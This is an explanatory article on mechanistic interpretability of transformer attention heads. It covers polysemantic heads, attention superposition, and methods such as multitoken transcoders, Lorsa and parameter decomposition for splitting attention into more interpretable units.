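The researchers looked for induction heads with a score that measures how much a head attends to the token after an earlier copy of the current one. Heads in early layers often copy after exact matches. Those in the middle layers match more loosely, so the score can underestimate them. Loose matching doesn't mean a head has several jobs, because "find a similar context and copy what followed" covers both exact and inexact matches, provided we can say what counts as similar for each head.

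### Three behaviors in one head

Researchers had previously studied an early-layer head for its part in tracking the width of a line of text. In HeadVis, Luger and colleagues saw it do three things:

| Behavior | Destination | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Line width | Line break | Previous line break |
| Years | "776" in "1776" | "1" |
| Split words | "ability" in "interpretability" | "interpret" |

The researchers applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the head's queries, keys and outputs. Each set formed three separate clusters, one for each behavior. Years and split words fell into different clusters, although they could count as one behavior, since in both cases the head connects pieces that the tokenizer has separated. The features that the head's weights treat as most similar to a year feature were also all about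 years.

The three behaviors covered most of the examples that Luger and colleagues looked at, and the researchers are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic. They treat PCA as a source of hypotheses, not a test, because a direction with high variance may have no effect on the attention score. A more direct test, which they have not done, would replace the head with three heads, one for each behavior, and check whether the three together reproduce its output.

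We can also recognize a head's behavior without knowing its limits. The head described above attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, and the researchers don't explain that unexpected cutoff.

### One job across different tasks

A head can also take part in several tasks by doing the same thing in each. Kamath and colleagues found two groups of heads in Haiku that help it judge whether a statement is correct. When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, "concordance" heads attend from the color to "banana". When it is asked whether a banana is red, "discordance" heads do so instead. When the researchers replaced "yellow" features with "red" ones in the queries of these heads, Haiku's answer changed from yes to no.

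The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", although the features involved were about intervals between numbers. The eigenvalues of W_QK were mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads, as we would expect if the heads respond to matches and mismatches in general. Kamath and colleagues have not established which other properties these heads can check.

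The answer-selection head that Luger and colleagues examined is harder to describe. In the earlier multiple-choice study, it attended to a "correct answer" feature and copied the option's letter. But none of the texts in which it was most active contained a multiple-choice question. PCA didn't help either, because the head's activations formed one continuous cloud.

Feature attributions suggested that the head behaved similarly in multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, it attended to content the model had marked as relevant, and did so when the model was about to produce something matching that mark. The payload was always a copy of what was stored at the source. But the features differed from case to case, and the multiple-choice feature at the destination never occurred together with the sentiment feature at the source. The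 head could therefore have one behavior or several that happen to look alike.

To decide between these possibilities, the researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that ended up nearby. They found features for other kinds of relevant content, which were nearly perpendicular to "correct answer" in the residual stream but close to it after the key weights were applied. The same was true on the query side. This supports the view that the head does one general job, although angles between keys can depend on how a model divides W_QK between W_Q and W_K.

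Luger and colleagues guess that this head has one job, but they aren't fully convinced. They examined only a few examples, and "relevant content" is too vague for us to know which new examples would count against the guess.

### Countries and cities

The fourth head attends mostly between places, people and teams. It attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd, but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. In a sentence written as a test, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi instead of Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. Luger and colleagues suspected that the head suppresses attention between things that belong together, and they called this same-set suppression.

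One test used 185 sentences that each listed five cities as "all cities in" a country, although one was in a different country. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If the head's attention did not depend on which country each city is in, this would happen in about 20 percent of sentences.

The researchers then compared the head's queries for countries with its keys for cities, after subtracting the average query and the average key:

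| Comparison | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Country and its own cities, in the residual stream | +0.17 |
| Country's query and its own cities' keys | −0.47 |
| Country's query and other cities' keys | +0.01 |

The head's weights thus reverse the usual similarity between a country and its cities. The exact cosines may depend on how the model divides W_QK, but the signs don't. The table shows that the head lowers the scores of a country's own cities without raising those of foreign ones. A foreign city gets more attention because the softmax compares it with cities that have lower scores. If every city in the sentence were foreign, this mechanism would not favor any of them.

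The results on ordinary text were less clear. Some of the head's strongest examples had nothing to do with places, and others showed attention between places in the same region. In one text, "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" gave 87 percent of its attention to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

Feature attributions offered a partial explanation. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and the most important pair matched an Ivory Coast feature at the destination with a Zambian feature at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written the Zambian features there. This is key-composition, and no one could have seen it from the tokens alone. The researchers then replaced Ivory Coast with other places:

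| Place at the destination | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| 51 other African countries | 0.27 (median) |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |

Zambia and its capital were suppressed, as the hypothesis predicts. But most other countries also attended to "a" much less than Ivory Coast did, so a mismatch with Zambia can't account for the full 0.87. The roles also differed from those in the test sentences, because here the place that didn't fit was the destination. Luger and colleagues believe they have isolated only part of what the head does with places.

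### How mixed is a typical head?

Four heads are too few to show how common these patterns are. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) measured where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attend when the model processes novels. Oskin excluded attention sinks and sorted the remaining attention into twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token or to distant content. For the median head, the most common operation accounted for only 23 percent of this attention. One head was nearly pure, 18 were mixed, and 1,005 were diffuse.

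The result depends on how finely the operations are divided. When Oskin grouped them into four families, 191 heads counted as nearly pure, and all of them attended to nearby tokens. The census also sorts attention by location, not by payload or by the reason for attending. It would count the line-width head's years and split words as the same operation, because the source is the previous token in both cases. But a head that always selects relevant content could look diffuse, because that content can be anywhere.

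Other methods of studying heads can make them seem more specialized than they are. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examines the ten features most associated with each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, and warns that a head with several roles may appear to have only one if that role dominates the top ten.

### Why a head can have several jobs

In an MLP layer, a neuron always writes along the same direction, and only the amount changes. If one neuron responds to both years and line breaks, its output alone doesn't distinguish them, so later layers need information from other neurons. A polysemantic neuron therefore involves superposition, in which the model spreads features over shared units.

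Luger and colleagues point out that a head can do more than one job because W_OV can write in many directions. Suppose a head copies a two-dimensional source vector unchanged, a year has the vector (1, 0), and a line break has the vector (0, 1). A later component that reads only the first coordinate will respond when the head attends to a year but not when it attends to a line break. If W_QK is also the identity matrix, years score highly with years and line breaks with line breaks, while mixed pairs score zero. The same head can therefore handle both without interference.

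A head can still be involved in superposition if it shares its jobs with other heads. Luger and colleagues didn't know whether the line-width head does this, and had no confirmed example of attention superposition in a large language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), a later study of a language model's weights, reports that attention computations usually span several heads.

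Because a head can use many directions, some single jobs are also hard to describe. If a head's two matrices had rank one, we could describe it by naming four directions, two for routing and two for the payload, but most heads have far more directions than that. Luger and colleagues suspect that some real heads cannot be approximated well by any sum of rank-one heads. They don't know whether most jobs need only two to six dimensions or whether some need nearly all of a head's dimensions.

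A high-rank matrix can still be easy to describe if one rule covers all its directions. A copying head may use all 64 directions of its payload, but "copy the attended token" describes them all. A high-rank matrix is hard to describe when no known rule connects its directions. For the answer-selection head, we can describe the payload in a few words. But the kinds of content it treats as relevant have nearly perpendicular features, so a precise description of its routing might have to list them one by one.

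### Testing a description

A description of a head is testable if it lets us predict where the head attends and what it writes in new texts, without first looking at the head's attention. These texts should include random ones where the head does little, not just its strongest examples. Luger and colleagues suggest that a language model could compare a written description with every example and report those that don't fit.

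Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, tested descriptions of routing in the form of programs. They showed a language model examples of a head's attention and asked it to write Python code that predicts the attention pattern from the text. They scored each program by its overlap with the real pattern:

    overlap = sum of the smaller weights / sum of the larger weights

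To calculate the overlap, take the smaller of the real and predicted weights for each pair of tokens, add these up, and divide by the sum of the larger weights. The median overlap reached 70 percent on simple children's stories, which may be less impressive than it sounds. If a head gives 80 percent of its attention to the first token and 10 percent to each of two others, a program that always chooses the first token scores 0.8 / 1.2, or 67 percent.

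Replacing heads with the programs is a stronger test. When Hayes and colleagues did this for the best-matched quarter of heads, perplexity rose by as little as 16 percent on average, while programs of the wrong type raised it by more than 1,000 percent after far fewer replacements. But in the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, deleting heads did no more harm than replacing them until about a quarter were gone. The researchers think many of these heads were mostly attention sinks. A replacement test therefore needs deletion as a baseline, which the copy-suppression measure already includes.

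These programs describe only routing, since the payloads still come from the model. They also take only the text as input, so to predict that "Ivory" attended to "a", a program would have to infer from the text that an earlier head had written Zambian features there.

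## Can attention be divided into better units than heads?

Some heads do several jobs, which is one reason to look for a different unit. Another reason is attention superposition, in which one attention behavior is spread over several heads, so no single head shows it clearly. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) proposed the idea by analogy with how models store more features than they have dimensions.

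Suppose a model has to learn three skip-trigrams with the same source token S. After S has occurred, X should be followed by x, Y by y and Z by z. One head can't do this, because its OV matrix receives only S and so adds the same vector, apart from scale, at every destination. Two heads can do it if, for example, the first head's payload from S adds 4 to the logit of x and 3 to the logit of y, and the second's adds 3 to the logit of y and 4 to the logit of z. When a head doesn't attend to S, it attends to a start marker with a payload of zero.

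| Destination | First head's weight on S | Second head's weight on S | Added to x, y and z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 4, 3, 0 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 4, 6, 4 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 0, 3, 4 |

The model promotes the right token each time, but neither head's payload favors y over its other outputs. Someone who studied the first head alone would conclude that it promotes x and miss its part in producing y.

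Anthropic trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which skip-trigrams of this kind were unusually common. When there were more skip-trigrams than heads, the models spread each one over at least two heads. It later turned out that two heads, one that copies and one that suppresses copying, can do the task perfectly, so heads were less scarce than Anthropic had thought. In a second toy model, from January 2024, Anthropic generated data from five artificial heads and trained two heads to imitate them. The two heads shared the five behaviors when the payloads were sparse, but mostly did not when the payloads were dense. These toy models show that attention superposition is possible under some conditions, but they don't establish whether real models use it.

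### What a better unit would have to do

Transcoders partly solve this problem for MLP layers. They are trained to reproduce a layer's output using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Luger and colleagues say that nobody knows how to do the same for attention. They expect the right unit to look roughly like a head, perhaps with a different head dimension. The line-width head should split into three such units, while the answer-selection head should stay whole. If a behavior spans several heads, one unit should combine the pieces from all of them. Together, the units should reproduce what the layer does.

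The existing methods treat the two halves of a head differently:

| Method | Routing | Payload |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output SAE | Left out | One direction per feature |
| Multitoken transcoder | Mixes the heads' recorded attention patterns | One direction per feature |
| QK diagonalization | Splits scores into matched pairs of features | Left out |
| Low-Rank Sparse Attention | Learns new QK matrices | One direction per unit |
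| Parameter decomposition | Splits W_Q and W_K into rank-one pieces | Splits W_V and W_O into rank-one pieces |

An attention-output SAE is the simplest of these. It breaks the finished output of an attention layer into features, so it can combine contributions from several heads. But it has no access to the source tokens and can't explain why the heads attended to them.

### Mixing existing attention patterns

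Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Progress on Attention*, developed the multitoken transcoder at Anthropic. They compare their results to preliminary experiments that a colleague might share at a lab meeting. The transcoder takes the residual stream over a whole text and predicts the output of one attention layer. Each of its features has three parts:

1. An encoder measures how active the feature is at each source token.
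2. A list of numbers, one for each head, mixes the heads' recorded attention patterns into a pattern for this feature, which carries the activation to the destination.
3. A decoder writes the result along one direction at the destination.

If A_h is the attention pattern of head h and l_h is the feature's number for that head, then

    feature's pattern = l_1 A_1 + l_2 A_2 + ...
    activation at destination = sum over sources of
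                                feature's pattern × activation at source

Jermyn and colleagues call the list of numbers a head-loading vector. Training fixes it for each feature, so it differs from the head loading that Kamath and colleagues calculate for one link in one text. The numbers can be negative. Many features attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, which may let them detect changes between neighboring tokens.

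The researchers trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attends to surprising items, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s or the first place where a repeating pattern in code breaks. Other features perform induction and rely mostly on known induction heads.

To test for superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second version in which each feature could use only one head. To reach the same error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features were also harder to interpret because they more often connected seemingly unrelated tokens. They call this a moderate reason to believe in attention superposition. The result is good evidence that one head per feature is too restrictive. But even without superposition, the restricted version would do worse if several heads did the same job, as induction heads often do, and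 each of those heads could still be easy to interpret by itself.

The behavior may span layers too. Jermyn and colleagues trained SAEs on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10, which contained the clearest induction heads. A single SAE for both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs with the same combined error.

Since each feature writes in only one direction, a head that copies many kinds of information has to appear as many features with nearly the same head-loading vector. The size of such a cluster roughly indicates how many payload dimensions a behavior has. Jermyn and colleagues expected many small clusters for skip-trigrams and a few large ones for induction, but they found a smooth range of sizes, both in their original analysis and with SAEs that covered two layers. So there may be no natural head dimension that a better unit should have. The clustering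 algorithm needs the number of clusters in advance, but the result held over a wide range of choices.

A multitoken transcoder can only mix the heads' existing attention patterns, which limits what it can separate. In the toy example, suppose we want a feature that attends to S from Y but not from X or Z. From X, only the first head attends to S, so l_1 must be zero. From Z, only the second head does, so l_2 must also be zero. The feature then can't attend to S from Y either. The transcoder also treats the attention patterns as given, so it can show which heads carry a feature but not what made those heads attend.

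### Splitting the scores

Jermyn and colleagues tried to address that second problem with QK diagonalization. They passed a head's queries through one encoder and its keys through another, and let each query feature interact only with the key feature of the same number:

    score ≈ q_1 k_1 + q_2 k_2 + q_3 k_3 + ...

Here q_i is the activation of query feature i at the destination, and k_i is the activation of key feature i at the source. They trained the encoders so that a softmax of these scores would reproduce the head's attention pattern. If this worked with few active features, the routing could be read as a short list of matches. In Wynroe and Sharkey's dictionaries, by contrast, every query feature could interact with every key feature.

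Splitting attention into features did not work well. The researchers struggled to reproduce the attention patterns accurately when they kept the number of active features far below the head dimension. In almost every variant, about a thousand induction features had nearly all the effect, however many features were available. When the researchers trained on several heads together, about half of the remaining features raised the attention scores and half lowered them, so their effects canceled out.

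Some induction features matched surnames, others syllables starting with C or K, and others words for directions. Jermyn and colleagues suspected that the design, rather than the training, caused the failure, and that a reasonable number of rank-one matches can't describe how attention patterns form. They turned to features with several dimensions on each side. Later in 2025, Anthropic introduced the QK attribution method described above, which keeps all pairs of features.

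### Learning new routing

The most direct way to find better units is to train a much wider attention layer that imitates the original with simpler heads. Jermyn and colleagues tried this before they built their transcoders. They penalized heads for high rank and found a few heads that each implemented a single skip-trigram, but they couldn't get the training to work well.

He, Wang and colleagues got a version of this idea to work by simplifying only the payload (*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, 2025). In their method, Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), each new head reads from one direction and writes to one, so its W_OV has rank one. Its QK matrix keeps the full head dimension, and the method learns it from scratch. At each token, only the most active heads contribute to the output.

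| | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | About 6,000 | About 32,000 |
| Separate QK matrices | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |

To keep the number of weights manageable, Lorsa heads share QK matrices in groups of 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama. He et al. note that such a group is almost the same as an ordinary head whose payload dimensions can't all be active at once. They treat the dimensions as separate heads because the dimensions often have related but distinct functions. In some groups, the functions had no clear connection.

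Accuracy fell sharply when He and colleagues tried to simplify routing too, by reducing the QK dimension below that of the original heads. Jermyn and colleagues had similar trouble with rank-one matches. Both results suggest that routing often needs many dimensions, though neither rules out that a better training method could make fewer dimensions work.

They also tested whether Lorsa needs new routing. Lorsa left 11.3 percent of the variation in the layer's output unexplained when its QK matrices were learned from a random start, and 12.4 percent when it kept the original QK matrices fixed. By this measure, the original routing does almost as well as new routing.

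To compare Lorsa heads with the features of attention-output SAEs, He and colleagues had GPT-4o write an explanation of each and use it to predict activations in other texts. They scored 100 heads and 100 features in each layer of Pythia-160M, and repeated the test for the source tokens that each head or feature drew on. Lorsa did significantly better in six of the 24 comparisons and worse in three, with no significant difference in the other 15. So Lorsa is about as interpretable as an SAE, and it also has source tokens and a QK matrix to inspect.

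Some Lorsa heads are very specific. For "36+62=" in Llama, three heads carry information about the first number to later tokens. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Other heads attend from every later token in the sentence back to words on a single topic, such as the presidency.

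He and colleagues also estimated how many original heads it takes to account for 90 percent of each Lorsa head in Pythia-160M:

| Original heads needed | Share of Lorsa heads |
|---|---|
| One | About 1/2 |
| Two | About 1/4 |
| Three | About 1/8 |
| More than three | About 1/8 |

By this count, about half of the units span several heads, although the paper's main text gives the share as about 25 percent. A unit can also span several heads without the kind of superposition shown in the toy example. For example, one Lorsa head performs induction only for the word "you" and draws almost equally on heads 0 and 7 in layer 5, each of which can be identified on its own as an ordinary induction head.

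The "you" head also illustrates a drawback of one-dimensional payloads. Separate Lorsa heads perform induction for last names, for abbreviations and for "ve". Luger and colleagues object that methods like this split a single behavior, such as copying, into many units because its payload has many dimensions. The same objection applies to multitoken transcoders and attention-output SAEs. The answer-selection head, which should stay whole, would presumably also be split.

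Most Lorsa heads never became active, and He and colleagues could not find any that worked together through query- or key-composition. OpenMOSS, the group behind Lorsa, has since combined it with transcoders for the MLP layers. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, can draw the resulting circuit maps for Qwen3-1.7B.

### Taking the weights apart

Lorsa replaces the layer with a different one that gives similar outputs, so its QK matrices need not resemble anything in the model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* starts from the model's own weights and uses adversarial parameter decomposition to write each stored matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces plus a small remainder. Unlike SVD's pieces, these don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has dimensions.

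The method trains the pieces so that the model needs only a few of them at each token. Removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, must not change the model's predictions. This is a stricter test than removing them all at once. If one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one shifts it by 5, so the method must count both as important. During training, it searches for the combinations of removals that change the predictions most.

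In the attention layers, the stored matrix W_Q stacks the query weights of all the heads. The pieces are

    W_Q = sum over c of p_c r_c^T        W_K = sum over d of k_d s_d^T

where r_c and s_d are directions in the residual stream. Each p_c and k_d has a block of coordinates for every head. Multiplying the two sums gives the QK matrix of head h:

    W_QK,h = sum over c and d of (p_c,h · k_d,h) × r_c s_d^T

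Each pair of a query piece and a key piece thus adds one term to the score, with a strength that can differ between heads. Suppose the destination has a component of 3 along r_c and the source has a component of 1 along s_d. If the pair's strength is 2 in one head and 1 in another, it adds 6 to the score in the first head and 3 in the second. This model uses rotary embeddings, which apply a rotation between p and k, so the strength also depends on the distance between source and destination.

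A query piece can pair with several key pieces, which QK diagonalization didn't allow. The dot product p · k also avoids the ambiguity discussed earlier, which affects angles between keys.

The researchers applied the method to a language model they had trained themselves, with four layers, six heads per layer and 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 available pieces, about 10,000 were in use, and each token needed 205 on average. In the second attention layer, which they call layer 1, only 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces were in use, giving 720 possible pairs, few enough to look at each one.

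### One behavior in several heads

Head 1 of that layer gives about 60 percent of its attention to the previous token, so it would normally count as a previous-token head. The decomposition traces this behavior to one query piece and one key piece, each important at more than 96 percent of tokens. They are strong at short distances and weak or negative at long ones. Because both are almost always active, they act much like the query and key biases discussed earlier.

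The same pair has this profile in several other heads. When the researchers removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query piece had almost no visible effect on average attention. The query piece also pairs with other key pieces, so this test alone could be misleading. Subtracting only this pair's contribution from the scores also eliminated the attention to recent tokens in the prompts they examined.

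One possible reason that several heads attend to the same tokens is that they carry different information, since a single head can move only 128 numbers from each source token. The researchers compared the directions that the heads read from and write to, giving more weight to directions along which the data vary. The read directions overlapped about as much as random ones would or slightly less, and the write directions about as much or slightly more. This fits the idea that the heads divide up the information, but the differences from chance were small, and the researchers call the evidence weak.

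The query piece also pairs with a key piece that responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words such as "the" and "and". This key piece is important at 16 percent of tokens. The pair directs attention to boundaries between parts of a text. Head 4 can attend to boundaries far back, heads 0 and 5 to those a few tokens back, and head 2 mainly to very recent ones. A model could use this information to close brackets or continue a list in the same format, but the researchers did not trace how later layers use it.

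Head 1 takes part in both behaviors, and each behavior involves several heads. A list of each head's jobs would therefore repeat the same two behaviors many times.

Some behaviors are concentrated in fewer heads. Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and pairs with two key pieces, one for "it" and one for "there" and similar words. Nearly all of this happens in head 3, with a smaller part in head 5. The match is crude, since "is" sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

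The decomposition does not reproduce the model exactly. When the researchers kept only the pieces marked as important, the prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model reached about 12 percent of the way through training. Unimportant pieces should also be removable in any combination, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the decomposition only partly meets this requirement. After 20 steps of searching for damaging removals, the predictions differed from the original model's by 0.83 on a scale where zero means identical, and after 160 steps they differed by 25. The researchers argue that complete resistance to such a search may not be desirable, but it is unclear how much is enough.

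### Is there attention superposition in real models?

In 2025, Jermyn and colleagues became more confident that attention superposition occurs across both heads and layers. Yet Luger and colleagues, who include Jermyn, still had no confirmed example in May 2026. These statements are compatible because the 2025 conclusion rests on transcoder results averaged over many features, while Luger and colleagues want an example of one specific behavior that is hard to interpret in any single head but becomes clear when several heads are viewed together. They exclude the heads that jointly track line width because each of those can be interpreted on its own.

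Parameter decomposition comes closer to such an example than the earlier work, since researchers used it to identify a behavior in several heads and remove it from all of them together. But previous-token attention doesn't qualify, because it is easy to see in head 1 alone. The boundary behavior is a better candidate, because in most heads it competes with other contributions to the score. Even so, the researchers could describe what it does in most of the heads one at a time.

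*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also uses "attention head superposition" more narrowly, for layers that spread their computations over a smaller number of heads, as in the toy example with three skip-trigrams and two heads. It does not report that the boundary or previous-token behavior is a case of this. There is therefore fairly good evidence that behaviors often span several heads, at least in small models, but much weaker evidence that this happens because models have too many behaviors for their heads.

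### Training heads to be readable

All these methods try to interpret a model after training. *Legible-by-Construction* instead changes the heads before training so that their payloads are easier to read. It passes each value through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1:

    value = sigmoid(W_V x_source)

Each coordinate of the value then measures how strongly some property is present at the source token. In an ordinary head these coordinates are arbitrary, but here the sigmoid comes between W_V and W_O, so mixing them would change the model's behavior. Extra terms in the training objective also push the coordinates to be active in few contexts and to stay near 0 or 1.

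The output matrix W_O is unrestricted. An earlier design forced each head to write in the directions of vocabulary tokens, which would have made its output readable by definition. In training, the heads learned to write the same vector everywhere, which encoded only how common each token is.

In five designs with 125 million parameters, 44 to 62 percent of the value coordinates became selective detectors. In the deepest layers, the share was 70 to 95 percent, including coordinates for abstract concepts and for people and plurals. The models predicted text about as well as an ordinary model, but each design was trained only once and at a single size. Some coordinates still respond to several unrelated things.

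The design leaves queries, keys and the softmax unchanged, on the view that routing is already readable. Jermyn and colleagues instead regard routing as the main remaining problem. They point out that when a model answers a multiple-choice question, all the interesting logic is in choosing which option to attend to. Readable values could show that a head had copied the letter B, but not why it attended to option B rather than the others.

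## Are routing and payload separate in a trained model?

Routing and payload can be separate in three senses. The formula for an attention head puts them in different matrices, W_QK and W_OV. A researcher may be able to change one without changing the other. And training may have produced a routing rule and a payload rule that each make sense on their own. The derivation of the two matrices proves only the first; the other two depend on the particular model.

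Routing and payload can usually be changed independently, with some care. The same source vector goes into the keys and the values, so editing it normally affects both. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues avoided this by editing the vector only where the heads computed their scores. Some architectures make this harder. In latent attention, for example, editing the shared compressing matrix changes both W_QK and W_OV.

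### The cost of storing three tokens in two tables

Even in the formula, the split limits what a head can do. A head has no table with three dimensions, so it has to store a skip-trigram as a product:

    effect on output = f(source, destination) × g(source, output)

Here f is the attention weight and g is the entry in the OV table. Elhage and colleagues found that a single head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

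Suppose attending fully to "keep" adds 5 to the logit of "mind" and 5 to the logit of "bay". With these attention weights, the head adds:

| Destination | Weight on "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.8 | 4 | 4 |
| at | 0.6 | 3 | 3 |

Different weights and payloads can't fix this. The two wanted entries multiply to 4 × 3 = 12, and the two unwanted ones must also multiply to 12, because both products contain the same four factors. Halving the weight from "at" and doubling the payload for "bay" keeps the wanted entries at 4 and 3 and lowers "at mind" to 1.5, but it raises "in bay" to 8. Competition from other source tokens doesn't help either, since it scales a whole row and leaves the ratio between "mind" and "bay" unchanged.

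Other parts of the model can compensate. The direct term W_U W_E could lower the logit for "bay" after "in", but it would do so in every text, including those without "keep". Elhage and colleagues often saw such unwanted combinations in their one-layer models. They think the model probably gains more than it loses overall, but they didn't measure how much prediction accuracy it loses.

A second head can remove the errors altogether. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) describes how two heads can store a large number of skip-trigrams that share a source, with no loss. The first head always attends to the current token and promotes its usual continuation. The second attends to the shared source if it is present, and adds nothing. If the source is absent, the second head attends to the current token and cancels the first. For our example, this gives:

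| Text so far | First head adds | Second head adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "keep … in" | mind +4 | nothing | mind +4 |
| "keep … at" | bay +4 | nothing | bay +4 |
| "in", without "keep" | mind +4 | mind −4 | nothing |
| "at", without "keep" | bay +4 | bay −4 | nothing |

In this solution, "keep" has no payload in either head. It affects the prediction only by drawing the second head's attention away from the current token, so someone who read only the OV tables would conclude that "keep" doesn't matter. The models that Anthropic trained were less tidy and divided the skip-trigrams between the two heads.

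### When the amount of attention is the message

Many descriptions of heads assume that routing determines where information comes from and payload determines what that information is. The rhyming head in Claude 3.5 Haiku fits well, because W_QK matches the sounds and W_OV just copies, but the model's concordance and discordance heads don't fit.

The concordance heads attend to "banana" when the stated color is yellow, and the discordance heads do so when it is red. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the color of a banana first and then compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this. Feature maps with frozen attention patterns showed that features on "banana" fed into the verdict in both prompts, but nothing about those features explained why they led to "plausible properties of things" in one case and "discordant statements" in the other.

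This case is unusually clear because "banana" comes before the color. The mask prevents it from receiving information from later tokens, so its residual vector and its payload in every head are the same in both prompts, and only the attention weights on "banana" can differ.

QK attribution showed where the difference arises. Yellow and banana features together raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered those of the discordance heads, while red and banana features did the opposite. A one-dimensional example shows how this can work. Let yellow be +1 and red −1, and let "banana" contain its usual color, +1. The concordance head has W_QK = 2 and the discordance head has W_QK = −2. If there is one other source with a score of 0, the weights on "banana" are:

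| Stated color | Concordance score | Weight | Discordance score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 2 | 0.88 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Red | −2 | 0.12 | 2 | 0.88 |

The concordance head's payload can be a fixed "this is plausible" signal, and the discordance head's payload can be a fixed "this is wrong" signal. W_QK makes the comparison, and the attention weight determines how strongly each signal reaches the destination.

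The numbers 2 and −2 are also the eigenvalues of these tiny matrices. Their signs match those of most eigenvalues in Haiku's two kinds of heads. This check doesn't depend on a trained dictionary of features, so it supports the attributions independently.

The interventions are stronger evidence. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries changed Haiku's answer from "Yes" to "No". It also made the concordance heads attend less to "banana" and the discordance heads attend more. Scaling the output of a single head of either kind could also reverse the answer, and scaling several heads together had a stronger effect.

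Changing the model's answer from "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took larger interventions than changing it from "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, and that the model answers "Yes" only if every check passes. One clear mismatch may be enough for a "No", much as a person can reject 24 × 4 = 1023331 from its size alone.

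The scores follow the same pattern when these heads check "18+5=23". A feature at "23" for numbers 5 apart raises the concordance heads' scores when the second number is 5 and lowers them when it is 6. It has the opposite effect on the discordance heads' scores. Again, the researchers saw no clear sign that Haiku first calculated the sum and then compared it with 23. They call their conclusions preliminary and don't know exactly which source features W_OV turns into a verdict.

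Similar heads exist in smaller models. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied how four open models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters detect mistakes in short word problems. Given "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", one head in Qwen-2.5-1.5B attends strongly between the matching first digits of 16 and 13, but not between the 6 and the 3. If both numbers are 13, it attends strongly between both pairs of digits. The researchers call such heads consistency heads. They also found heads that attend when the numbers differ.

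Consistency heads compare the two written numbers without checking the sum. If the text wrongly gives 16 both times, the digits match and the head responds as it would to a correct solution. Qwen-2.5-1.5B correctly judged both the right and the wrong version of a problem in about 60 percent of pairs when the wrong version had a single error, but in only 12 percent when it repeated the error. The model still completed "5 + 8 =" correctly every time. The correct result becomes readable only in later layers, after the consistency heads have compared the numbers.

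Bertolazzi and colleagues then replaced the activations of six consistency heads with those from a prompt whose two numbers disagreed, and used six random heads for comparison. Replacing the consistency heads' activations largely controlled whether the models reported an error. This shows that the heads matter, but it doesn't isolate the effect of their attention weights. The change to the queries in Haiku is better evidence that the message is in the routing.

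### Learning both halves at once

Training adjusts W_QK and W_OV together, and the current values of each affect how the other changes. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2026) analyzes this in a one-layer model trained on artificial sentences. In these sentences, some words, like "cat", indicate which word comes next, while others, like "sat", occur in every kind of sentence.

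Under their simplifying assumptions, two numbers describe everything the model learns. One is the strength of the payload, v. The other is the strength of the routing, which determines α, the share of attention on informative words. With M possible answers, the numbers grow at rates proportional to

    payload:  α / (e^(αv) + M − 1)
    routing:  α (1 − α) v / (e^(αv) + M − 1)

Routing and payload both start at zero. The rate at which routing changes has the payload v as a factor, so routing can't improve until the informative words have a useful payload. As αv grows, the predictions get better and both routing and payload change more slowly. If the payload is learned much faster than the routing, the model can make good predictions before its attention becomes selective.

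The correct answer's logit exceeds the others by αv. A model with α = 0.25 and v = 16 makes the same predictions as one with α = 0.8 and v = 5, because αv is 4 in both. In simulations, Vashisht and Ramaswamy brought the prediction error close to zero whether routing learned 100 times as fast as the payload or 100 times as slowly. Attention ended up almost entirely on the informative words when routing learned faster, and nearly uniform when it learned more slowly.

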